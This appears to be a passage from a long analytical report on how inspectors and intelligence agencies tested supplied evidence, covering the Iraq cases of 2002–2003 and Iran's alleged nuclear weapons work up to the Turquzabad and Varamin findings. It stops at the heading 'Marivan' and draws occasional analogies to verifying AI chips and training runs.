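Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, as the United States was preparing for war. One American concern was that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service had sent the CIA three reports about this, one of which gave what it called the verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons. A sale of that size would have been difficult to hide, because it was about a sixth of Niger's annual production and French-led companies controlled the mines. But the CIA had only a transcript, so it could not check the agreement for a false signature or the wrong stamp.

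On 9 October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers describing an alleged deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned other agencies that month that it seriously doubted the papers. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and they went on answering questions about the deal without mentioning the doubts. In December the State Department publicly accused Iraq of hiding its efforts to get uranium from Niger, and the IAEA asked for the evidence. On 28 January 2003, President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

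The United States gave the IAEA the papers in early February, nearly four months after they had arrived in Rome. It did warn the Agency that it had concerns about them, as the CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) records. The IAEA found several kinds of error:

| What the Agency could check | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Dates | One document put a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000". That day was a Friday. |
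| Names and offices | A letter from October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Other people and government bodies had the wrong titles. |
| Legal authority | The agreement cited a legal provision that was out of date. |
| Forms | The letterheads had flaws, the stamps looked wrong, and there were misspellings and forged signatures. |

A calendar was enough to show that the weekday was wrong, and an internet search was enough to identify the former minister. To check the letterheads and signatures, the IAEA had to obtain real letters from the government of Niger for comparison. It later needed similar methods for documents about Iran.

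The presidential commission says the IAEA concluded "immediately" that the papers were forgeries, and officials said the decisive checks took a few hours. The IAEA then spent several weeks comparing the letters with genuine ones and consulting outside experts. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic, and four days later the CIA told American officials that it did not dispute this. In April the CIA withdrew the three original reports, which had seemed to support the letters, because it had concluded that they were based on the same forgeries.

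The forgery alone did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium. The Irish Times' *US, British claims relied on fake documents, ElBaradei tells UN* reports that ElBaradei called the specific allegations "unfounded", but the British government maintained that its own claim rested on other intelligence. After the invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons, questioned Iraqi officials, and found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The only offer of uranium it found came from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, and Iraq appears to have turned him down.

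These forgeries were unusually bad. A forger with a genuine letter to copy and a list of ministers could have avoided most of the errors in the table, and the IAEA would then have needed much longer to expose them. The case supports giving inspectors documents early and in their original form more than it supports the idea that inspectors will always spot a fake.

### Real tubes and a disputed purpose

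In 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was buying thousands of aluminium tubes, and they examined samples after a shipment was seized on its way there. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactors or bombs. The Department of Energy thought Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. Authentication could not settle the disagreement, because both were assessing the same genuine tubes.

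Much of the dispute was about technical questions that the agencies could have answered. The tubes were 81 mm across and made of a very strong aluminium alloy, which the CIA considered a sign of nuclear use. But Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used the same alloy in its Nasser 81 rocket, and the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the old rocket's tubes. The two main rocket analysts at the US Army's intelligence centre, whose opinion increased the CIA's confidence, did not know the rocket's dimensions. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the CIA declined, on the grounds that it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

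The tubes could have worked as centrifuge parts, but poorly. Government scientists estimated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built with them to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever operated.

On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that there was no indication Iraq had tried to import the tubes for centrifuges, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though it found some evidence that fit this explanation poorly. For example, Iraq was willing to accept lower-quality tubes from its own factories while demanding very precise ones from abroad. The group attributed this mainly to poor management and to engineers' fear of their superiors.

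The forged letters also affected this dispute. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, partly because of the reports about Niger.

An AI verification body could face a similar dispute if a state admitted having the chips but said it used them for weather forecasting. The inspectors in Iraq handled this question well because they had records of Iraq's declarations from years earlier, which included ordinary rockets that nobody had thought very important at the time.

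### What Powell told the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the American case to the Security Council. He showed satellite images, played intercepted conversations and described what informants had said. It was an unusually large public disclosure of intelligence, and inspectors already in Iraq could check some of it.

Powell showed images of an ammunition depot and said that a truck beside one bunker was there to clean up chemical spills. The truck was gone in a later image, which he took as a sign that Iraq had removed chemical weapons before an inspection. The images were real, but they showed only trucks and bunkers, and the presence of chemical weapons was an interpretation. Blix answered on 14 February that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected inspectors there, that the images had been taken several weeks apart, and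 that the movements could just as easily have been routine. The Iraq Survey Group later found no significant stocks of chemical weapons and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making them.

His most frightening claim was that Iraq made biological weapons in factories mounted on trucks and railway wagons. This came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped build such a unit at Djerf al Nadaf, a group of warehouses near Baghdad. Between January 2000 and September 2001, American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said.

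The Germans would not let the Americans interview their source, Curveball. A CIA doctor met him once to take blood for a medical test, and noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. His statements were translated from Arabic or English into German, and then into English, before most American analysts read them. In December 2002, after a German representative had privately warned that he might be a fabricator, the CIA asked again for access to him and for permission to use his information publicly. The Germans refused access but agreed to publication as long as the source was protected. Under these terms, Powell could present Curveball's claim to the Security Council even though the CIA could not question him about it.

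Powell cited other informants as support. One had provided a single report about mobile facilities and retracted it after the war. An official notice had warned in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report from the files. German officials told the Los Angeles Times they had said all along that they could not verify Curveball's account, and the Americans had reassured them that three or four sources agreed with it. These officials had an interest in shifting the blame, but the presidential commission also found that German warnings had reached the CIA. Senior officials there disagreed about who had heard them.

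Powell also said that an eyewitness had been present at an accident that killed 12 technicians, but Curveball's German handlers said he had only heard rumours of one.

### What inspectors found at Curveball's warehouse

A few days after Powell spoke, UNMOVIC inspected Djerf al Nadaf. The visit was on 8 February according to the Los Angeles Times, but on 9 February according to a footnote by the presidential commission, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *UNMOVIC Discredited "Curveball" in February 2003*. Curveball had said that trucks could enter the building from either end, but the inspectors found no suitable doors, and a solid wall blocked the way. Their samples from the floor and walls tested negative for dangerous microbes.

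The negative samples were weak evidence, since the alleged accident had happened more than four years earlier. The wall was much stronger evidence. Intelligence services had already noticed it in satellite images in 2001, but most American analysts decided it was temporary or that Iraq had put it up to deceive them. In about three and a half hours at the site, the inspectors saw that it was permanent, which contradicted an important part of a story that had been circulating for three years.

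Blix reported on 7 March that inspectors had found no evidence of mobile biological weapons factories. After the invasion, American troops captured two trailers that the CIA announced were such factories. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers made hydrogen. It also found Curveball's personnel file, which showed that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, before he could have done the work he described. The CIA did not interview him until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports in May.

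American intelligence was right about Iraq's missiles. Iraq's own test data showed that the Al Samoud 2 could fly further than the permitted 150 km, so the finding did not depend on trusting an informant. UNMOVIC had Iraq destroy about 70 of the missiles in March 2003.

The Security Council never voted on whether Powell's claims were true. In November 2002 it had found that Iraq remained in breach of its disarmament obligations and had given the country a final chance to comply. The following March the United States, Britain and Spain dropped a second resolution, in which the Council would have found that Iraq had failed to take that chance, and went to war without it.

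### What the tips yielded

Before the invasion, inspectors checked about three dozen sites that British and American intelligence had said contained prohibited weapons. Blix said they found no such weapons at any of them, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*. In February 2003 he said that only three of the sites inspectors had visited on the basis of intelligence had produced any result. One tip led to documents about enriching uranium with lasers. Other tips led to conventional weapons, which Iraq was allowed to have.

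Britain gave UNMOVIC about 30 pieces of intelligence on 19 sites, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the war. By the time the war began, UNMOVIC had visited seven of the sites, examined part of another and used ground-penetrating radar at one more, leaving about half uninspected.

These results were terrible for the claim that Iraq had large stocks of weapons, but the tips were more useful for choosing where to look. British intelligence counted three finds in roughly the first 550 inspections and credited its own information with two of them. If that is right, inspectors were much more likely to find something when they followed a British tip than on an ordinary inspection. But the count comes from the agency that supplied the tips, and many of the ordinary inspections were at sites the inspectors already knew well.

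The agencies could explain any one empty site by saying that Iraq had moved the weapons, but this explanation became less convincing as the empty sites accumulated. If Iraq did have weapons, and each tip had a one-in-ten chance of leading to some of them, 36 independent visits would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of finding none. The tips were not independent, since several could have come from one bad source, or Iraq could have been warned of many visits in the same way. Even so, the failures should have made both governments less certain. Blix was becoming less certain himself, and told them in February that he still tended to think Iraq was hiding weapons, but that there might not be many.

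## Authenticating supplied documents: the alleged studies on Iran, 2005–2015

The IAEA had quickly recognised the Niger letters as forgeries. In 2005 it learned of a much larger set of documents about Iran, which it called the "alleged studies" documentation. Nobody has found an error in them as plain as the wrong weekday in one of the Niger letters. The Agency spent ten years trying to work out whether the documents were genuine and whether Iran had done the work they described.

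### What the files contained

The alleged studies documentation ran to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, according to the annex to the IAEA's November report on Iran (IAEA, 2011). The Agency said only that a member state had supplied it. Raw Story (2008) reported that American intelligence had acquired the documents in 2004 from an unknown source, mostly as electronic files allegedly stolen from an Iranian researcher's laptop. There is still no confirmed public account of who handled the files before American intelligence acquired them.

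The files covered three kinds of work, most of it from 2002 and 2003:

- Uranium conversion. The "green salt project" was a plan for making uranium tetrafluoride, a green powder. A plant can process the powder further into gas for enrichment or into metal.
- High explosives. In an implosion bomb, explosives all around a uranium core must go off at almost the same instant to compress it. The files described work on exploding bridgewire detonators, in which a burst of current vaporises a thin wire, making the timing very precise.
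- A missile warhead. Under the name Project 111, engineers studied how to fit a new spherical payload into the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile. They ran at least 14 versions of the design through computer models of the stresses of flight.

Iran could offer an innocent explanation for some of this work taken alone. For example, oil companies and armies also use such detonators. The three projects looked much more suspicious together, because a country building a nuclear missile would need all of them.

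### What Iran was allowed to see

The Agency told Iran about the allegations from 2005 onwards, but it needed the supplier's consent to show Iran the documents. According to the *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, Iran saw papers on green salt in 2006. The Agency received permission to show those on high explosives only in early February 2008, and those on the missile in the middle of that month. DefenceTalk reported that the last permission came days before the Agency was due to finish a report in which it complained that Iran had not responded. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said the Agency should have shown Iran the material two or three years earlier.

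Iran never received copies of the documents. In an Iranian statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, officials said the Agency had given them a list of the documents but could show them only electronic versions, because the United States had refused permission to hand over the documents themselves. ElBaradei confirmed the restriction in another *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* and called it unfortunate. He said the Agency itself had received much of the information only in electronic form.

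The United States may have had a good reason to refuse, since a copy can show which version of a document leaked and so who had held it. But the refusal also prevented a useful test. Iran was best placed to compare the documents with genuine ones, because it had the ministries' filing systems and could question everyone named. Someone shown a file only on another person's screen can dispute its contents but cannot examine its hidden data for signs of editing. Logs from an AI training run would raise the same problem, since they have no paper original either.

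Iran could have done a lot to address the documents without having copies of them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) records that in August 2008 the Agency suggested that Iran mark which parts of the documents were correct and which were fabricated, produce the originals of certain letters, and let inspectors talk to the people named and visit three workshops. The Agency also offered to discuss ways of protecting secrets about conventional weapons. Iran had sent a 117-page reply in May, which concentrated on defects of form and format, but by the September report it had provided nothing that the Agency requested in August. A year later Soltanieh told the Agency that the matter was "closed", according to The Financial Express' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*.

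### How the Agency tested the files

The Agency explains why it judged the material "overall, credible" in the "Credibility of Information" section of its 2011 annex. Some of its reasons bear on whether the documents were authentic, some on whether Iran did the work, and several show only that the pieces of information were consistent with each other.

The IAEA relied heavily on agreement between documents. One document described a 2003 experiment with a hemispherical explosive shell, whose dimensions were consistent with those of the payload that, according to another document, Project 111 engineers were trying to fit into the missile. Either a real programme or a careful forger would produce that match. It would be strong evidence of authenticity only if the two documents had reached the IAEA by separate routes. They may have arrived by the same route, since the IAEA described both in 2008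 as parts of the documentation it was discussing with Iran.

Iran had more difficulty explaining the amount of technical detail. The missile studies included many reports by six engineering groups, and the Agency found the reports consistent with each other. Iran said that anyone could have fabricated electronic files, but the Agency replied that forgery was unlikely because the material was so extensive and complex. This is a good reason to doubt that someone like the forger of the Niger letters produced the files, but a weaker reason to doubt that a government with its own missile engineers and weapons designers did. Some governments with those resources also had a motive to incriminate Iran.

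The Agency also assessed what the payload could have been, with help from experts from countries that had not supplied the information. They considered chemical and biological weapons, ordinary explosives, a satellite and a device for producing an electromagnetic pulse, and concluded that only a nuclear weapon fitted all the information. In May 2008 Iran agreed that, if the information behind this assessment were true, it would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. The dispute was therefore about whether the information was authentic, unlike the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, where everyone accepted that the tubes were real and argued about their purpose.

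Only one of the Agency's steps was authentication in the strict sense. The Agency met the supplying state several times to ask what forensic tests the state had run on the documents and to learn more about its sources. The Agency did not publish the answers, so other governments could not judge how good the tests were. It was also relying on forensic work by a party to the dispute.

### Whether several suppliers meant several sources

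In 2008 the Agency said that the documentation "appears to have been derived from multiple sources over different periods of time". By 2011 it had also received information from more than ten member states, including records of purchases, travel and payments. It described its sources as independent but did not name the countries or explain how it had ruled out a shared origin.

The kind of record matters more here than the number of suppliers. If a company in a third country has an order from an Iranian buyer in its own files, that order did not come from a laptop stolen in Tehran. The Agency itself uncovered some attempted purchases, including an enquiry about a high-speed camera of a kind that engineers can use to film explosive tests. Iran later confirmed the enquiry but said that the camera was for conventional work and that it never bought one. The procurement record was thus authentic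 and accurate, but it did not establish what the camera was for.

The Agency also used interviews to gather evidence that did not depend on the files. In 2007 a member of the smuggling network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology told the Agency that Iran had also received information on the design of a nuclear explosive. The Agency also tracked down a foreign explosives expert who, according to one member state, had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. It verified through three separate sources, including the expert himself, that he had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

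The expert's stated job was making tiny diamonds, which manufacturers produce by setting off explosives in a closed chamber. This process requires some of the same skills as weapons research. The interview showed that Iran had access to the expertise, but not that Iran had used it for a bomb.

Iran supplied some corroboration too. It confirmed that some of the people, places and organisations in the documents existed, and that it had developed bridgewire detonators and fired two or three of them within about a microsecond of each other. Two Iranian researchers had presented a paper on the subject. This doesn't prove the documents genuine, because a competent forger would build a false story around true facts like these.

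Correct names are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose someone initially thinks the documents are equally likely to be genuine or forged. Genuine documents would almost always have the names right, but a good intelligence service forging them might also get the names right four times out of five. Correct names should then raise the probability that the documents are genuine from 50 per cent to only about 56 per cent. If a forger would get some other detail right only one time in ten, finding that detail correct would raise the probability from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

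The order in which the information arrived is also somewhat suspicious. As of May 2008 the Agency could not show Iran any link between the uranium project and the missile project, but it later saw documents that established one. That year it also told the Board that it had almost no information on bomb components, on the initiators that start the chain reaction, or on the related physics. By 2011 governments had given it information on all three. They may have looked harder for what the Agency said it lacked, or released material they had been holding back, but a forger would also have known from the Agency's statements what information was missing.

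An Iranian commentary, Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, was wrong to argue that everything in the annex went back to the laptop, because the annex covers computer studies from 2008 and 2009, years after the reported theft. But the Agency acknowledged that most of its details about the AMAD Plan, its name for the programme before 2004, came from the alleged studies documentation. The additional sources gave more support to the general picture than to any particular document.

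### The case that somebody forged them

The American journalist Gareth Porter made the most persistent case for forgery, first in a series of articles and later in a book, *Manufactured Crisis* (2014). In *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (IPS, 2009), he accused the Agency of making little effort to test the documents or question the governments that held them. The Agency's 2011 account of its meetings with the supplier answers part of this charge, though the Agency did not say when they took place.

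One of Porter's arguments concerned a business letter that had nothing to do with green salt. The copy supplied to the Agency had handwritten notes mentioning people named elsewhere in the documents, but Iran produced the original, which had no notes. According to IPS, Soltanieh said that an Agency team had examined this original in Tehran in January 2008 and accepted it as authentic. Porter inferred that somebody had added incriminating notes to a genuine letter.

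He may be right, but a letter often exists in more than one copy, and the recipient may have written on one that Iran did not produce. An examiner could have compared the notes with the handwriting of the people thought to have written them, but Iran did not make those people available and the supplier did not release a good copy. Even a match would have proved only who wrote the notes, not that the project they mentioned had gone ahead.

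Soltanieh and Porter also pointed out that the documents lacked the security markings expected on papers about a secret weapons programme. This argument seems weak, because engineers' working files often lack official stamps and a forger could have added one in a few minutes.

Porter's argument about the missile is better. The drawings showed the simple cone-shaped nose of the original Shahab 3, although Iran was already developing a missile with a differently shaped nose, which it tested publicly in August 2004. A forger working before that test would probably not have known about the new shape. But a team studying warheads in 2002 might reasonably have started with the missile then in service. The Agency did not address the point in its 2011 or 2015 reports.

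Staff at the IAEA also disagreed. Parts of a draft by its Safeguards Department leaked in 2009, and Common Dreams (2009) reported that the documents behind the draft had caused a serious conflict inside the Agency. The IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009) said the Agency had "no concrete proof" of a nuclear weapons programme, past or present. ElBaradei told the Board that September that the authenticity of the information was among the most difficult and important remaining questions. Amano replaced him in December and published the annex two years later. The Agency had more information by then, but the two directors may also have differed over how much doubt was acceptable.

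Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer who had directed IAEA inspections in Iraq, also criticised the annex. In a January 2012 Bloomberg article, he argued that nearly all the evidence concerned work before 2004, and that only three items suggested Iran had continued afterwards. Two came from unnamed governments, so outsiders could not assess them. The third, on neutron initiators, reminded him of a two-page document that the Agency had received in 2009. According to Kelley, ElBaradei had rejected that document because it had no date, markings or known history. It also contained language errors that a native Persian speaker would be unlikely to make. The Times of London then published it.

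Kelley could not say for certain that the Agency had relied on the same document in 2011, and his criticism did not depend on all the older files being forged. An agency may have genuine documents about past activity and then receive a false one that makes the activity look current. Its confidence in the older documents could make it less careful in checking the new one.

### The leaked graph

In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph with Persian labels that appeared to show the energy released by a nuclear explosion. Officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear work had leaked it. The physicists Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress soon pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the graph contained an enormous numerical error, which they thought scientists in a national weapons programme would be unlikely to make. The error was a reason for suspicion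 but did not prove forgery, because a researcher could have mislabelled an axis.

Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded in *Intel Inside* (2012) that the IAEA had probably seen the graph before the leak and that its staff had discussed whether it was genuine. He based this on conversations with people likely to know. He thought too little was known about the graph for it to support the allegations. Amano would not say whether the Agency had the graph.

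Amano's silence was consistent with originator control, but it kept him from reassuring member states. He could not say whether the Agency had rejected the graph or relied on it without disclosing what a government had given him in confidence. Announcing a rejection would have shown that the Agency tested supplied documents seriously, but if it had relied on the graph, member states had a strong reason to ask what else came from the same supplier.

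### The flawed plans that the CIA gave to Iran

Critics could also point to a case in which American intelligence had certainly produced misleading nuclear documents. In Operation Merlin, the CIA altered plans for a firing set, the electrical device that triggers a bomb's detonators, so that anyone who followed them would waste time on something that did not work. In early 2000 a Russian engineer working for the CIA delivered the plans to Iran's mission in Vienna. The journalist James Risen described the operation in his 2006 book *State of War*. More details emerged in January 2015 at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking information about the operation.

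Suppose inspectors later found those plans in an Iranian office. The document would be real, Iran would have possessed it, and ordinary tests would find no sign of later tampering. Yet the plans would be American work, and Iran's possession of them would not show that it had asked for them. To interpret the discovery correctly, the inspectors would need to know who made the plans and how they got there, which the CIA would have had strong reasons not to tell them.

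Bloomberg reported in February 2015, citing two Western diplomats, that the trial might lead the IAEA to reassess some of its evidence. No public evidence indicates that the Merlin plans were among the alleged studies, and the operation does not show that the CIA ever gave the IAEA a forgery. The CIA sent the plans to Iran to mislead its engineers, whereas the alleged studies supposedly came from Iran. But the operation weakens the argument that no government would have the skill or the will to fabricate nuclear designs. It also gives a verification body reason to ask each supplier whether it or an ally has ever passed false technical material to the accused state.

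### Russia's complaint about "intelligence-driven" safeguards

The Iran dispute became part of a wider argument about how the IAEA should work. After its inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, the Agency began to supplement its inspections with more third-party information, meaning information from anyone other than the Agency or the inspected state. Most of this came from open sources, but some was intelligence from governments. The Agency called this approach "information-driven" safeguards, while Russian diplomats called it "intelligence-driven". Hibbs reports that the diplomats objected when Amano published the annex.

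Russia worried that bad information might give the United States and its allies a pretext for interfering in countries friendly to Moscow. It also disliked how the Agency had handled the information about the foreign explosives expert, who had worked in the Soviet weapons complex. Iran took up the complaint and claimed to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned states. Soltanieh told the Board that Western countries wanted to use the new approach to enter the "national security domain" of developing countries.

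Russia and Iran both had an interest in weakening the case against Iran, but that does not invalidate the complaint. Hibbs, who supported the new approach, pointed out that a government may deliberately degrade its photographs before sharing them, which makes them harder to authenticate.

The IAEA could hardly have refused all outside information. Iran had built its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret and declared them only after the IAEA had learned of them from others. The IAEA's statute also asks members to share information they think would help it.

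In August 2014 the Secretariat explained to the Board at length how it plans inspections and reaches conclusions about each state. It said it would go on using third-party information, but would assess its credibility, compare it with other information and raise any questions with the state concerned. Member states welcomed these assurances at the IAEA's General Conference that September, although Russia remained critical. The assurances did not give an accused state a right to copies of supplied intelligence, and they set no minimum amount of corroboration for a finding.

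### What the Agency concluded in 2015

Iran began cooperating more after it signed a framework agreement with the IAEA in November 2013. In July 2015 it reached a nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, and on the same day agreed a timetable with the IAEA for resolving the old questions. Iran provided written explanations in August, and the IAEA sent follow-up questions and visited several sites. The IAEA issued its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) on 2 December.

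The Agency did not deliver one verdict on the documents. It assessed each area separately, and its wording was generally firmer where it had support from outside the files:

| Subject | Support from outside the files | The Agency's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Iran confirmed much of the information about its organisations but denied that they were part of a weapons programme. | Before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. |
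| Computer modelling | Published Iranian papers shared wording and some technical values with studies that governments had supplied. | Iran modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. |
| Detonators and explosives | Iran admitted developing the technology and showed some of it to the Agency. | It had features relevant to a nuclear explosive, and it also had other uses. |
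| Uranium for the programme | Inspectors visited a mine and checked Iran's nuclear material accounts. | The Agency found no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond activities Iran had since declared. |
| Missile warhead | Inspectors visited two workshops named in the documents. | The workshops existed and matched their descriptions. The Agency gave no separate verdict on the warhead studies. |
| Test preparations and the warhead's firing system | The Agency had received nothing new since 2011. | It gave no separate verdict. |

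The shared wording in the modelling papers was useful evidence because the Agency had found the published papers itself. But a forger could also have found them and copied from them, so matches with unpublished text would have been stronger evidence. Iran showed the Agency a doctoral thesis in April 2015 and said the published papers were based on it, but the Agency did not say whether the supplied studies matched any unpublished part of the thesis.

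The workshops would have been harder for a forger to describe accurately, because that required knowing the inside of particular buildings. Visiting the workshops therefore strengthened the case that the documents came from someone with real knowledge of Iran, but it could not show that anyone had made warhead parts in them more than a decade earlier. Iran chose when the visits took place, and it provided only a video of the outside of a third workshop, which was no longer in business.

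The Agency judged the process described in the green salt papers to be "technically flawed and of low quality" compared with what Iran already had in its declared programme. The papers might have been forged, since it is unclear why Iran would design an inferior process, or a secret project might have used contractors without access to the best Iranian expertise. The Agency did not choose between these explanations. It also said that one indication that Iran had made neutron initiators was weaker than it had previously thought, but did not say whether this was the evidence Kelley had criticised.

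At Parchin, a large military complex, the Agency lost a great deal by relying on old clues. A tip from a member state led inspectors to visit twice in 2005, but they did not go to the building that governments later reported contained a large steel chamber for explosive tests. By the time the Agency asked to see the building in 2012, the chamber might already have been gone. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran rebuilding walls, replacing part of the roof and scraping away soil nearby. Kelley doubted that such a chamber was well suited to the alleged experiments.

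When Amano entered the building in September 2015, he found no chamber. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for making explosives there, but samples showed no trace of such chemicals. New satellite images, one set from a commercial supplier, supported earlier indications that a large cylinder had been at the site in 2000. The Agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, but it did not conclude that Iran had carried out nuclear weapons experiments there. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to establish a connection with nuclear material.

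Overall, the Agency assessed that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. This work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some skills. The Agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009, although in 2011 it had said that some might still be continuing. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* reports that the US State Department called the result consistent with its own long-held view. That agreement added little corroboration, because American intelligence had reportedly supplied much of the underlying material.

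### How the Board closed the file

On 15 December 2015 the Board voted unanimously to close its investigation of the alleged weapons work. It made no finding of noncompliance based on the alleged studies and did not rule on whether the documents were genuine. The Board had found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, because of secret nuclear work and undeclared material that inspectors had confirmed and Iran had largely admitted.

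The unanimous vote in 2015 is weak evidence that governments believed the documents, because the nuclear deal could not take effect until the Board closed the file. Even a government convinced that Iran had hidden a weapons programme had a reason to vote yes. The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* complained that on most of the 12 subjects the Agency had merely repeated its evidence from 2011. The complaint was fair, but the Agency could not have established much more without the original documents, the people named in them or an undisturbed site at Parchin.

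Iran accepted the closure but disputed the assessment. Its new ambassador, Reza Najafi, said Iran's studies of technologies with both civilian and military uses had always been for peaceful or conventional military purposes. By then Iran had confirmed that some of the people, organisations and workshops named in the documents were real, but it still denied that the weapons programme described there had ever existed.

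## From a stolen archive to a formal finding: Iran since 2018

When the Board closed its file on Iran's alleged weapons work in December 2015, it did not settle whether the supplied documents were genuine. Just over two years later, Israeli agents stole a much larger set of papers about the same programme from a warehouse in Tehran. This time inspectors took samples at some of the places identified through intelligence, and in June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance.

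### What Israel took and how the Agency used it

Agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the warehouse on the night of 31 January 2018 and cut open its safes. They took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs holding another 55,000 files, according to *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal. Israeli officials thought the agents had taken between a fifth and a half of the archive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the theft that April, and Israel shared the material with the IAEA. American and British intelligence officials called the files genuine, but their governments were friendly to Israel and they did not publish any forensic tests.

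The Agency took more than a year to question Iran about the places described in the papers. It sent three letters in July and August 2019, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). In one it asked about natural uranium used at an unknown place, and in the others it asked about two sites and gave their coordinates. It attached the detailed information behind each request. Iran had never received copies of the documents in the earlier dispute, but this time it did. Iran itself mentioned "copies of papers presented to Iran by the Agency" in its statement in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 March 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020). In 2025 Iran complained that the Agency had provided no detailed information, which is hard to reconcile with that statement.

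Iran refused to answer the letters. In January 2020 it wrote that the Board's 2015 decision had closed the questions about its past activities and that it would not recognise allegations about them. The Agency replied that its questions came under Iran's safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement giving inspectors wider access, which Iran was then applying provisionally. The Agency had the better argument, because the Board's closing of an inquiry into weapons research did not cancel Iran's duty to declare its uranium.

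### Turquzabad

Turquzabad was an open-air store in Tehran where Iran kept shipping containers. Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about it in September 2018, separately from the announcement of the archive, and said Israel had found another warehouse, which held nuclear equipment and material. Iran was already emptying the site by then. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that commercial satellite images showed items leaving between mid-July and mid-August 2018, and the ground being scraped and landscaped from early November.

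In January 2019 the Agency asked Iran whether it had stored nuclear material there, and Iran said no. Inspectors took samples the next month and found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Further analysis found particles of slightly depleted uranium and of low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236. Almost no uranium-236 exists in nature, but it forms in reactors, so some of this uranium had probably been in one. The Agency told Iran that the particles resembled others found in the country years earlier, which had come from imported centrifuge parts.

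According to the Arms Control Association, Iranian officials first suggested that a private company had used the site to store equipment from a uranium mine. That could explain some natural uranium, but not enriched or depleted uranium. By 2022 Iran was suggesting that someone had contaminated the site deliberately.

The Agency concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both, and that some had left the site intact. Iran said workers had dismantled every container on the spot. It promised information on where the pieces went but had provided none by the time of the IAEA's February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

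### Varamin

Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004, long before the theft. It refused the inspectors access in January 2020 but let them in after an agreement that August. Their samples contained processed uranium particles consistent with uranium conversion.

Iran said the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. Commercial satellite images from 1999 to 2004 did not support this, and sodium sulphate production would not explain the uranium. The Agency assessed that Varamin had been an undeclared pilot plant, used between 1999 and 2003 to mill uranium ore and convert it to oxide. It also assessed that the plant had made, on a laboratory scale, uranium tetrafluoride (the "green salt" of the older documents) and uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. In 2022 the Agency had said only that this laboratory work was possible.

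The Agency also thought that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad. Iran objected that this conclusion depended on a single poor satellite image, but the Agency said its sample results also supported it. But Varamin could not fully explain what was found at Turquzabad, because the work at Varamin would not have produced the enriched and depleted particles.

### Marivan

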